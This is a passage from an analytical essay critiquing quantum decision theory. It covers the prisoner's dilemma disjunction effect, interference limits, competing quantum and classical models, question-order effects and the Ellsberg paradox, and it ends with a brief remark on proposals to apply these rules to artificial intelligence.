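The payoff formula also fails when players know the other's move, a case in which the theory allows no attraction. If the other player has defected, the choice is between a sure 25 and a sure 30, so cooperation has a utility factor of 25/55 = 0.45, but only 3 per cent of players cooperated. If the other player has cooperated, the utility factor is 75/160 = 0.47, and 16 per cent cooperated.

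These values assume a belief parameter β of zero, which is hard to defend for a choice between two certain amounts. But no single positive β fits both rates. To get 3 per cent after defection, β must be about 0.66, and the predicted rate after cooperation is then about 0.1 per cent. Any rule that depends only on the difference between the player's own two payoffs, such as the logistic rule, also predicts the wrong order. People cooperated more often when it reduced their payoff by 10 than when it reduced it by 5, presumably because some of them wanted to return a favour.

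Yukalov and Sornette allow for such motives by letting the payoffs stand for utilities, and they suggest measuring typical utilities from the choices of informed players. This is a reasonable way to find f, but it removes the link between the utility factor and the stated payoffs that made the predictions for lotteries possible.

The payoff formula sensibly makes f rise with the reward for mutual cooperation. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) compares four games that differed only in this reward, and cooperation rose from 23 to 60 per cent as the reward increased. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 1,993 participants, who also cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid better relative to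 mutual defection.

### Why cooperation gets the positive sign

The attraction index, which decides the sign for lotteries, favours defection in a prisoner's dilemma. Each payoff of defection is higher than the corresponding payoff of cooperation and has the same probability, so defection has the higher score for any value of c. At c = 1/2, the scores are 316 for cooperation and 364 for defection. The 2014 article's rule for lotteries also favours defection.

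Yukalov and Sornette therefore use a different rule for the game. In 2018, they argued that people facing uncertainty prefer to remain passive, and that not betraying is the passive choice. The table shows the effects of this change and of the source of f.

| Source of f | Rule for the sign | Predicted cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs (0.465) | Attraction index | 21.5% |
| Payoffs (0.465) | Preference for the passive act | 71.5% |
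| Measured choices (0.095) | Attraction index | 0%, after the cut-off at zero |
| Measured choices (0.095) | Preference for the passive act | 34.5% |

Only the last combination comes close to the observed 37 per cent, and it uses neither of the article's rules for lotteries. The payoff formula without attraction would predict 46.5 per cent, which is closer than the other three combinations.

The size of the attraction factor q also changes. For its fourteen choice problems, the 2018 article adjusts the quarter law to the share of irresolute choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation and defection have utility factors of about 0.1 and 0.9, so the choice is far from irresolute. Taken on its own, it should have an attraction factor of 1/6, which would give a predicted cooperation rate of 26 per cent. Yukalov and Sornette return to 0.25 because the players know nothing about each other's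 actions.

Their earlier articles give other reasons for the positive sign. The 2014 article attributes it to a human propensity for cooperation that goes back to hunter-gatherers, and *How brains make decisions* adds the presumption of innocence. *Quantum probabilities of composite events in quantum measurements with multimode states* (2013) also discusses the game. In its account, attraction factors normally scatter around +0.25 and −0.25 and cancel out over many players, but a "spontaneous breaking of interference symmetry" makes them positive for cooperation. This phrase describes the data in the language of physics but does not explain why the effect favors cooperation rather than defection.

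The two explanations can also predict opposite choices. In many social dilemmas, cooperating means doing something, such as paying into a common fund, while defecting means doing nothing. A preference for passivity would then favour defection, while a propensity for cooperation would still favour cooperation. Even in the laboratory version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player has to pick one of two options, and cooperating is passive only in the story, where it means staying silent.

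### Too much interference for two modes

With two modes of hesitation, the attraction factor q cannot exceed the utility factor f in size. If f is 0.10, then q can be at most 0.10 and cooperation at most 20 per cent. Both the observed rate of 37 per cent and the theory's prediction of 35 per cent exceed this limit.

For lotteries, one can always suppose that the chooser has further hesitations. Here the article specifies the modes as the two possible actions of the other player, and the calculation of f even gives their separate contributions, ½ × 0.16 = 0.08 and ½ × 0.03 = 0.015. Interference is strongest when the two amplitudes point the same way, and cooperation then reaches

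(√0.08 + √0.015)² = 0.164

The largest possible attraction factor is therefore 0.069, little more than a quarter of the one in the prediction.

A second hesitation with two modes, such as whether to trust the experimenter, would make four combinations and raise the limit to 33 per cent, which is still too low. A hesitation with three modes would be enough. The limit is also too low for the Indiana experiment, where it is 24.5 per cent but the observed rate was 34 per cent. The observed rates in the other two experiments are within their limits of 50 and 98 per cent.

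Dividing by the total of the squared amplitudes, as Favre and colleagues do, also gets round the limit. If the two amplitudes for defection largely cancel, the total shrinks and cooperation gets a larger share of it. For example, an angle of 90 degrees for cooperation and about 145 degrees for defection gives cooperation a share of 37 per cent. But the utility factors would add up to 3.9 instead of one, and the attraction factor of cooperation would be zero, so the split into utility and attraction would lose its meaning.

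The mathematician Andrei Khrennikov avoids the restriction by replacing the cosine in the interference term with a coefficient λ that can exceed one. For cooperation, his formula is

0.37 = 0.095 + 2λ√(0.08 × 0.015)

and λ comes out at 3.97, although no angle has a cosine of nearly 4. For defection, with contributions of 0.485 and 0.42, the same calculation gives λ = −0.30, which an ordinary angle can produce. Khrennikov describes coefficients above one with a hyperbolic cosine. According to *Interference Effects in Quantum Belief Networks* (2014), this "quantum-like" approach grew out of the view that the probabilities in the prisoner's dilemma are neither classical nor quantum in the traditional sense. Yukalov and Sornette claim to use the standard mathematics of quantum measurement, so this solution is not open to them.

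### Expectations and equilibrium

The theory assumes that each player expects the other to cooperate with probability 1/2, but it predicts that 35 per cent of players will cooperate. Players who understood the theory would know their expectation was wrong.

In this game, correcting the expectation makes little difference. If players expect cooperation with probability c, the utility factor is 0.16c + 0.03(1 − c), and the expectation is correct when

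c = 0.16c + 0.03(1 − c) + 0.25

This gives c = 0.322, slightly below the original prediction. The change matters more for Croson's data, where equal weights give an attraction factor of 0.195. If the players correctly expected 70 per cent to cooperate, the utility factor rises from 0.505 to 0.575 and the attraction factor falls to 0.125. Some of the apparent interference would then come from equal weights understating how much cooperation the players expected.

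Players' expectations are probably more accurate than a guess of 1/2. In the four games that Charness and colleagues compared, participants' beliefs about cooperation closely followed the actual rates, which ranged from 23 to 60 per cent.

In other games, the assumption changes the prediction substantially. Suppose that two hunters can each get 4 by hunting a stag, but only if both do so, while either can get 3 by hunting a hare, whatever the other does. With c = 1/2, the stag has an expected utility of 2 and a utility factor of 0.4. Because the stag also has the lower attraction index, the theory subtracts 0.25 and predicts that 15 per cent will hunt it. But if the hunters expect only 15 per cent to do so (c = 0.15), the utility factor falls to 0.17, and after subtracting 0.25 the theory predicts that nobody will hunt the stag.

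The 2018 article mentions that mutual betrayal is the Nash equilibrium of the classical game, but it does not define an equilibrium for its own model. It assumes that each player expects the opponent to cooperate or betray with equal probability. One could add an equilibrium condition, as in the equation for c above, by requiring that the probabilities each player expects of the opponent match those the model predicts.

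In economics, quantal response equilibrium already combines probabilistic choice with this kind of consistency. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995. Each player chooses by a rule such as the logistic one, using expected payoffs calculated from the other player's actual choice probabilities. Better actions are more likely, but players make mistakes, and each takes the other's mistakes into account.

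For the game with payoffs of 75, 25, 85 and 30, defecting pays 10c + 5(1 − c) = 5 + 5c more than cooperating. The equilibrium condition is therefore

c = 1 / (1 + exp(φ[5 + 5c]))

A steepness φ of 0.078 gives the observed cooperation rate of 37 per cent when players don't know the other's choice. With the same φ, the logistic rule predicts cooperation rates of 40 per cent when players know the other has defected and 31 per cent when they know the other has cooperated, but the observed rates were 3 and 16 per cent. No value of φ can fit all three observed rates. The gain from defecting without information is a weighted average of the gains in the two informed cases, so the predicted rate must lie between the two informed rates, whereas the observed 37 per cent is above both.

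Quantal response equilibrium in this simple form therefore makes the players' expectations consistent but cannot produce a disjunction effect. Quantum decision theory can produce the effect but does not make the expectations consistent. A fair comparison would use games with many different payoffs, fit φ to some of them and predict the rest. It would also give the quantum theory a utility factor that can be calculated in advance.

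### Other quantum models of the game

Busemeyer and colleagues' 2006 model also uses interference, but derives it from a process of thought. It has four amplitudes, one for each combination of a belief about the opponent and an intended action. When the player learns that the opponent has defected, only the two amplitudes with that belief remain. Without information, the player's state is an equal superposition of the states for known defection and known cooperation. A matrix that depends partly on the payoffs then changes the amplitudes for a certain time, and the squares of the final amplitudes give the probabilities.

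The interference comes from one entry in the matrix, which links "the other defects and I defect" to "the other cooperates and I cooperate". If that entry is zero, the disjunction effect disappears. Busemeyer and colleagues compare the link with Shafir and Tversky's suggested explanation, quasi-magical thinking. People may reason as if an opponent who thinks like them will do whatever they do, so that their own cooperation seems to bring about the opponent's. This reasoning no longer makes sense once the opponent has moved.

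Unlike a general preference for passivity, this model gives a reason for the sign that applies to the game itself. But it needs four parameters to describe three percentages and still does not fit them exactly. For the Indiana experiment it produces cooperation rates of 12, 19 and 31 per cent, while the observed rates were 9, 16 and 34.

The reason is again the limit on interference. When the uninformed state is an equal superposition of the informed ones, the uninformed cooperation rate cannot exceed ½(√c₁ + √c₂)², where c₁ and c₂ are the informed rates. For informed rates of 12 and 19 per cent, the limit is 31 per cent, which is what the fitted model gives. The model can come near the observed 34 per cent only by overstating the other two rates. For Shafir and Tversky's data, the limit is 16 per cent, and unequal weights in the superposition would raise it to 19 at most, so no model of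 this type can reproduce their cooperation rates of 3, 16 and 37 per cent. Such a model could fit the averages over the four experiments (15.5, 33.5 and 45 per cent), because the limit for these is 47 per cent.

Pothos and Busemeyer presented another quantum model in 2009, for both the prisoner's dilemma and the repeated gamble. More models have followed, and *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* (Busemeyer, Asano and Lu, 2025) compares how well eight quantum models account for five findings. These are the disjunction effect, the effects of predicting the opponent's move on the player's own action in simultaneous games and in sequential games, and the effects of question order and of non-binding promises.

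Such a comparison tests a theory much more strictly than the single figure of 35 per cent does. The effect of predictions is particularly relevant to quantum decision theory. If stating a prediction settles the player's hesitation, as observing the slits settles a particle's route, the attraction factor should vanish and cooperation should fall to an average of the informed rates, weighted by the predictions. Yukalov and Sornette's rules for the game do not cover such cases.

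In *Quantum Probabilistic Models Revisited*, Moreira and Wichert (2016) reviewed quantum decision theory and three other quantum models of this effect, and concluded that the models work only for very small decision problems. In a game with ten players who each have two actions, each player faces 512 possible combinations of the others' moves. If each combination is a mode, the limit on interference practically disappears, so tests can't rely on it.

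### Classical explanations of the same data

A simple classical explanation is that uninformed players are confused and some of them guess. This would move their choices towards 50 per cent, as happens in the prisoner's dilemma. But Busemeyer and colleagues point out that guessing cannot explain the repeated gamble, where the share willing to play fell below one half, to 36 per cent.

Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, question the assumption that every uninformed player acts like someone who knows the opponent's move. In their model, players can have any degree of expectation that the opponent will defect, and those who are unsure form groups with their own defection rates. Suppose that 10 per cent of players feel certain of defection, another 10 per cent feel certain of cooperation, and the rest are unsure. If 56 per cent of the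 unsure players defect, the overall rate is

0.1 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.63

which is the observed defection rate, and the laws of probability hold throughout. Nasu and Maruyama prove that their model can reproduce any three defection rates strictly between zero and one, including every set that the standard quantum-like model can produce. That removes the claim that the data rule out classical probability, but it also means that these three rates could never have contradicted the model. To test it, one would have to ask players how sure they are and check whether the unsure ones cooperate more.

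Nasu and Maruyama also discuss an objection by Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, who distinguish what the opponent does from what the participant hears about it. The law of total probability concerns a single situation, in which the opponent has made one move or the other. Telling the participant which move the opponent made creates a new situation, and the law does not require people to behave the same way in it. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) similarly concludes that Bayesian models cannot produce a disjunction effect, but classical models can if they drop the Bayesian restrictions and allow one decision to affect the next.

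In a classical model by Fisher, Borghetti and colleagues, memory follows the ordinary laws of probability, but errors in retrieval lead to apparent violations. The model can produce all the qualitative patterns of interference that a quantum model of Busemeyer's type can, although the quantum model tends to produce a wider spread of effects.

### Games played with quantum devices

Quantum game theory is usually about players who try to maximise their payoffs in a quantum game, whereas quantum decision theory uses quantum mathematics to describe how people choose in an ordinary game. In *Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies* (Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein, 1998), the players of a prisoner's dilemma act on entangled quantum objects, and a measurement of these objects determines the payoffs. The players can then make moves that have no classical counterpart, and with such moves the game stops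 being a dilemma. Frackiewicz and colleagues give each player two additional quantum moves and find equilibria that are better for the players than mutual defection, though not as good as full cooperation. These equilibria cannot explain why Shafir and Tversky's students cooperated, because the students had no quantum devices.

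## What the quantum formalism adds

In quantum decision theory, a choice probability is the sum f + q. Any observed share fits this formula, because one can always set q to the share minus f. For the sure 3,000 in the 1979 problem, q is 0.316 with the 2018 utility factor. But q is zero if f comes from the logistic rule with φ at 0.0055, because that rule already gives the observed 80 per cent. An experiment can therefore test a rule for f together with a rule for q, but not the sum alone.

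### What remains without Hilbert space

The 2018 rules use very little of the Hilbert space formalism. The utility factor comes from Luce's choice axiom. The sign of the attraction factor comes from payoffs and powers of ten, and its size comes from an integral over an assumed density. Even the alternation law needs no amplitudes, because it follows from the choice probabilities and the utility factors each summing to one.

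The amplitudes impose one restriction, a limit on q for a given number of hesitation modes. But Yukalov and Sornette don't use this limit, and their prediction for the prisoner's dilemma exceeds it.

In 2022, Yukalov himself restated the theory "without involving any quantum formulae", because most researchers are unfamiliar with them. He made the sum of utility and attraction an axiom and derived the quarter law without interference. All that remains of quantum theory is an analogy between the wave-particle duality of physics and the duality of reason and emotion. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* likewise treats the resemblance to quantum measurement as an aid to finding axioms that use only classical notions. Without the Hilbert space, the 2022 version still predicts the majority choice in every Kahneman and Tversky problem it covers.

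Among their arguments for the formalism, Yukalov and Sornette stress that the same mathematics describes quantum measurements and human decisions. This is elegant, and it may have led them to look for a second term. But we can't use any result from physics to predict how many people will choose a given lottery.

They also regard choice as probabilistic by nature, and criticise theories that add random errors to a deterministic core. This view does not require quantum theory, since Luce's choice axiom is entirely classical and already makes choice probabilistic.

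Yukalov and Sornette's best argument is generality. Other quantum models of cognition usually fit several parameters to one effect, whereas their rules apply to any choice between lotteries. This is an advantage because general rules are easier to refute. But it comes from the rules for f and q, which work equally well without amplitudes.

Quantum decision theory allows any choice probability, because the number of modes, the lengths of the vectors and their phases are all free. One could reply that no mathematical structure makes predictions by itself. In *Quantum Decision Theory and the Ellsberg Paradox*, al-Nowaihi, Dhami and Wei (2018) write that their own quantum model needs more than Hilbert space, just as Newton's laws need initial conditions to predict an orbit. But Newton's laws restrict the possible orbits whatever the initial conditions are.

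### When the order of questions matters

Some psychologists use Hilbert space in a way that does restrict the data. In a 1997 poll, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Among those who answered both questions, 53 per cent called Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 59 per cent did when asked about Gore first.

In a quantum model, answering a question changes the person's state, as a measurement changes a particle's. Let the operator A keep only the part of the state that corresponds to "yes" on question A, and let B do the same for question B. Both are projectors, so applying either one twice has the same effect as applying it once. The probability of answering yes to A and then yes to B is ⟨ψ|ABA|ψ⟩. For two no answers, we replace A with 1 − A and B with 1 − B, where 1 is the identity. Adding the operators for these two cases gives

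ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA

The right-hand side stays the same if we exchange A and B. The share of people who give the same answer to both questions therefore cannot depend on the order of the questions, even though the share of yes answers to each question can. In the Clinton and Gore poll, 78 per cent of people gave the same answer to both questions in either order. In 2014, Zheng Wang, Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues tested the equality on 70 national surveys and found close agreement.

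This prediction has no free parameters and holds for any state and any two projectors. David Kellen and colleagues later found classical models that also satisfy the equality, so satisfying it does not prove that judgement is quantum. The quantum model also has trouble explaining why people who answer question A, then B, then A again usually repeat their first answer, because projectors that produce an order effect imply that some people will change it.

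Yukalov and Sornette's theory makes no comparable prediction. Its prospect operators are not projectors, so the derivation does not apply to them. Also, nothing in the 2018 rules depends on an earlier question. Yukalov and Sornette describe the theory as covering a single step and leave sequences of decisions to later work.

### The Ellsberg paradox

In the problems so far, people knew the probabilities of the payoffs. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which they do not. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are either yellow or black in an unknown proportion, and one ball is drawn. You first choose whether to win $100 if the ball is red or $100 if it is black. Most people choose red. You then choose between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is either red or yellow and one that pays $100 if it is either yellow or black. Most people choose the bet on yellow or black.

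No fixed set of probabilities explains both choices. Betting on red rather than black implies that red is more likely than black. Preferring a bet on black or yellow to one on red or yellow implies the opposite, since yellow wins in both bets. People seem to prefer bets with known probabilities, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion.

The 2018 rules cannot predict a preference in these choices. If yellow and black are equally likely, red and black each offer a one-in-three chance of $100, so they have the same utility factor and the same attraction score. The tie rule doesn't help, because the probability of winning nothing is also the same. A prediction requires adding the principle that people avoid uncertainty, which Yukalov and Sornette recommend for simple cases. The quarter law then predicts that 75 per cent of people will choose the known probability in both problems.

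In *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility in a Quantum Probabilistic Framework*, Aerts, Haven and Sozzo (2016) report an experiment with colleagues and friends. They found that 68 per cent preferred red to black and 69 per cent preferred yellow or black to red or yellow. (They mention 57 participants, but their counts add up to 59.) The prediction of 75 per cent is reasonably close to both.

Their own model keeps expected utility but lets the probabilities depend on a cognitive state. The state is a vector with one amplitude for each colour, and the squared lengths are the person's probabilities. Considering a choice changes the state. A person who dislikes ambiguity moves towards "there are no black balls" when comparing red with black, and towards "there are no yellow balls" in the other problem. The states that Aerts and colleagues fit to their data imply these probabilities:

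| Choice | Red | Yellow | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red against black | 0.333 | 0.619 | 0.047 |
| Red or yellow against yellow or black | 0.333 | 0.042 | 0.624 |

The expected utilities depend only on these numbers. The phases make the two states orthogonal but don't affect which bet the person prefers. A classical model in which beliefs change with the question would give the same result.

In their fit, Aerts and colleagues also treat a share of people as if it were a difference in utility. They require the expected utility of red to exceed that of black by 0.68 because 68 per cent chose red. By the same method, an even split would require a difference of 0.5, although in their theory indifference means a difference of zero.

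The approach does cover cases that Yukalov and Sornette's rules cannot distinguish. In one example by the economist Mark Machina, an urn has ten balls that are red or yellow and ten that are black or green, with unknown proportions within each ten. Two of the bets pay as follows, in dollars:

| Bet | Red | Yellow | Black | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

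If the four colours are equally likely, the two bets are the same lottery, with a quarter chance of 50, a half chance of 25 and a quarter chance of nothing. The 2018 rules therefore predict an even split. People tend to prefer bet 1, but they reverse this preference when the red and green payoffs are swapped in both bets. This reversal is also a problem for several leading classical theories of ambiguity. Aerts and colleagues can reproduce the reversal by letting the state differ between the two choices, but their model could reproduce the opposite pattern just as easily.

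Pierfrancesco La Mura's projective expected utility (2009) changes the value of the lottery itself. It represents a lottery as a vector of amplitudes and adds terms for pairs of payoffs to the usual single-payoff terms. If all the pair terms are zero, it reduces to expected utility. La Mura derives the theory from axioms about preferences and applies it to the Allais paradox. The theory ranks all lotteries, so it can predict how much money a person would accept instead of a lottery, whereas Yukalov and Sornette's theory only gives the shares of people choosing each option. La Mura also proved that every finite game between players with such preferences has an equilibrium. The 2018 article defines no equilibrium for its model.

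### A prediction for the unknown urn

People do not always avoid ambiguity. *The Ellsberg paradox* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2016) uses an experiment in which Stephen Dimmock and colleagues asked 666 Dutch people about two urns. The known urn held 100 balls, ten in each of ten colours. The unknown urn held the same colours in unknown proportions. The known urn gave a 10 per cent chance of winning when one colour won and a 90 per cent chance when any of nine did. Other urns with two colours gave a 50 per cent chance.

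The experimenters then varied the known urn until the participant liked both urns equally. The known urn's chance of winning at that point is the matching probability. When the original chance was 0.1, the average matching probability was 0.22, so people tended to prefer the unknown urn. At 0.5 and 0.9, the averages were 0.40 and 0.69, so people tended to avoid the unknown urn.

The principle that people avoid uncertainty gives the attraction factor the wrong sign at 0.1, and it also predicts poorly at 0.5. If the known urn's attraction factor is always +0.25, half of people will choose that urn only when its utility factor is 0.25. Its chance of winning must then be a third of the other urn's 0.5, or about 0.17, which is far below the observed 0.40.

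al-Nowaihi and Dhami assume that people simplify the unknown urn. They imagine one with only two balls, filled by drawing twice from the known urn and replacing the ball each time. A ball labelled 1 wins and a ball labelled 2 loses. If p is the chance of drawing a winning ball from the known urn, the possible contents have these amplitudes:

| Balls drawn | Amplitude |
|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | p |
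| 1, then 2 | √(p(1 − p)) |
| 2, then 1 | √(p(1 − p)) |
| 2, then 2 | 1 − p |

Classical probability gives no reason to prefer either urn. Two winning balls have probability p², and one of each has probability 2p(1 − p) and wins half the time. The total probability of winning is p² + p(1 − p) = p.

For the quantum calculation, al-Nowaihi and Dhami remove the case with two losing balls and rescale the remaining state to length one. They then calculate the amplitude for reaching this new state from the original one by way of each remaining case. It is p√(p/(2 − p)) for two winning balls, and (1 − p)√(p/(2 − p)) for each of the two mixed orders. Nobody can tell from the finished urn which ball went in first, so they add the amplitudes of the mixed orders before squaring. An urn with two winning balls looks different, so they add its probability separately:

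Q(p) = [p³ + 4p(1 − p)²] / (2 − p)

If people follow projective expected utility, this quantum probability of winning is also the predicted matching probability. It is higher than p when p is below 0.4 and lower than p when p is above 0.4, which fits the change from seeking ambiguity to avoiding it.

al-Nowaihi and colleagues tested the formula with 295 students at Qingdao Agricultural University in China, who could win 10 yuan. They found the sure amount that each student considered as good as each bet and calculated the matching probabilities from those amounts. After they removed inconsistent answers, between 259 and 263 students remained for each value of p.

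| p | Dutch average | Qingdao average | Quantum prediction | Classical forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.186 | 0.171 | 0.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.404 | 0.417 | 0.414 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.726 | 0.695 | 0.708 |

The quantum predictions are close in all six cases. For Qingdao, only the prediction at 0.9 differs significantly from the average, at the 5 per cent level but not at 1 per cent. The Dutch average of 0.22 is further from the prediction of 0.171 than al-Nowaihi and Dhami recognise. They divide the difference by the standard deviation, 0.25, and find it insignificant. But the standard error is about 0.01, so the prediction is about five standard errors from the average.

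The classical forecasts in the table come from the source-dependent model, which weights probabilities differently in the two urns. With Prelec's weighting function, it implies a straight line:

−ln(−ln m) = a + b[−ln(−ln p)]

where m is the matching probability. Each forecast uses the line through the other two Qingdao averages. The results are almost the same as the quantum ones, but the classical model needs two estimated parameters and the quantum formula needs none.

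al-Nowaihi and colleagues also report no significant difference between the models, but their published test again divides by a standard deviation instead of a standard error. The coefficients they print for the classical model also contradict one another, so the test is not much help.

The Qingdao experiment tested a formula that was already in print, so it is better evidence than a fit to old data. However, the formula's result depends heavily on which amplitudes one adds before squaring. At p = 0.5, adding none gives 0.25, adding the two mixed orders gives 0.417, and adding all three gives 0.75. The classical answer is 0.5, so removing the interference does not restore it. The calculation also removes only the urn with two losing balls and keeps the mixed urns at full weight, although a draw from a mixed urn wins only half the time.

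The probabilities do not add up to one either. At p = 0.5, a bet on ball 1 has a quantum probability of 0.417, and by symmetry so does a bet on ball 2. These sum to 0.833, although one of these balls must be drawn. Al-Nowaihi and colleagues accept this as a feature of quantum probability, but in standard quantum theory the probabilities of all possible outcomes of a measurement add up to one.

According to al-Nowaihi and Dhami, Busemeyer and the computer scientist Peter Bruza concluded that the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes give the quantum approach no unique advantage, because classical models with weighted probabilities can handle them too.

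### Predicting a crowd and advising a person

Yukalov and Sornette call their approach "not a descriptive, but rather a normative, or prescriptive theory" because it makes predictions without fitted parameters. But a normative theory concerns what people should choose, and predicting what they will choose does not establish that, even if the prediction uses no fitted parameters.

The predicted shares are useful to someone dealing with many people. An insurer might want to know how many customers will buy a policy, whether or not their reasons are good. But a person deciding whether to buy it needs to know which option is better for her.

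It isn't clear how a person choosing between lotteries could follow the theory. If it predicts that 73 per cent of people will take a sure 3,000 over the gamble on 4,000, she could choose at random, taking the sure gain with that probability. But if she prefers the sure gain, she would get the gamble 27 per cent of the time for no benefit, because in expected utility theory a random choice between two options is never better than the better option.

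She could instead always choose the more attractive lottery, but a lottery can have the higher attraction score even if it pays less than the alternative whatever happens.

Expected utility theory can claim to be normative because its axioms are conditions on preferences that a person can consider and accept, and someone who accepts them all has a reason to maximise expected utility. Yukalov's axiom, by contrast, only states that the choice probability is f + q. The same article calls the rational side of a decision prescriptive and normative and describes the irrational side as its opposite, so q, which represents the irrational side, is outside the normative part.

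Worry and regret are real harms, and a sure gain may be worth more to someone because it spares her both. This is a reason to include those harms in her utility, according to how much they affect her. But the quarter law gives only an average over many people, and Yukalov says that measuring the influence of emotions seems impossible for a single person and a single choice.

There is a better argument for caution when the probabilities are unknown. Under a rule by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, people should judge each bet by the lowest probability of winning they consider possible. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on black might have no chance. A bet on yellow or black wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on red or yellow might win with a probability of only 1/3. People who follow the rule therefore make both of the popular choices,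 and the rule doesn't need an attraction factor.

Wei, al-Nowaihi and Dhami, in *Can quantum decision theory explain the Ellsberg paradox?*, suggest that violations of classical probability may reveal a fault in the theory rather than irrational behaviour. That may be right as a description, but someone who followed their quantum probabilities could lose money. Suppose she values small sums in proportion to their size and owns two tickets for the unknown urn at p = 0.5. One pays 10 yuan if ball 1 is drawn, and the other pays the same if ball 2 is drawn. She values each ticket at 4.17 yuan, so she would sell both for 8.40 yuan, although together they are certain to pay 10.

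Yukalov and Sornette also propose that artificial intelligence should decide by these rules. They assume that it has to imitate human thought, and conclude that it must combine utility with attraction, which would make its decisions a type of quantum decision making. In 2022, Yukalov wrote that creating artificial intelligence requires explicit rules for the influence of emotions. A year later, *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* clarified that such a system need not run on quantum devices, and extended the approach to networks that could represent a society, the neurons of a brain or an artificial intelligence. Yukalov and Yukalova's 2026 article on decision networks keeps the rules for utility and attraction. These rules could be useful in a program that simulates how people choose, but a program that chooses on someone's behalf has no evident reason to copy that person's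 attraction factor.
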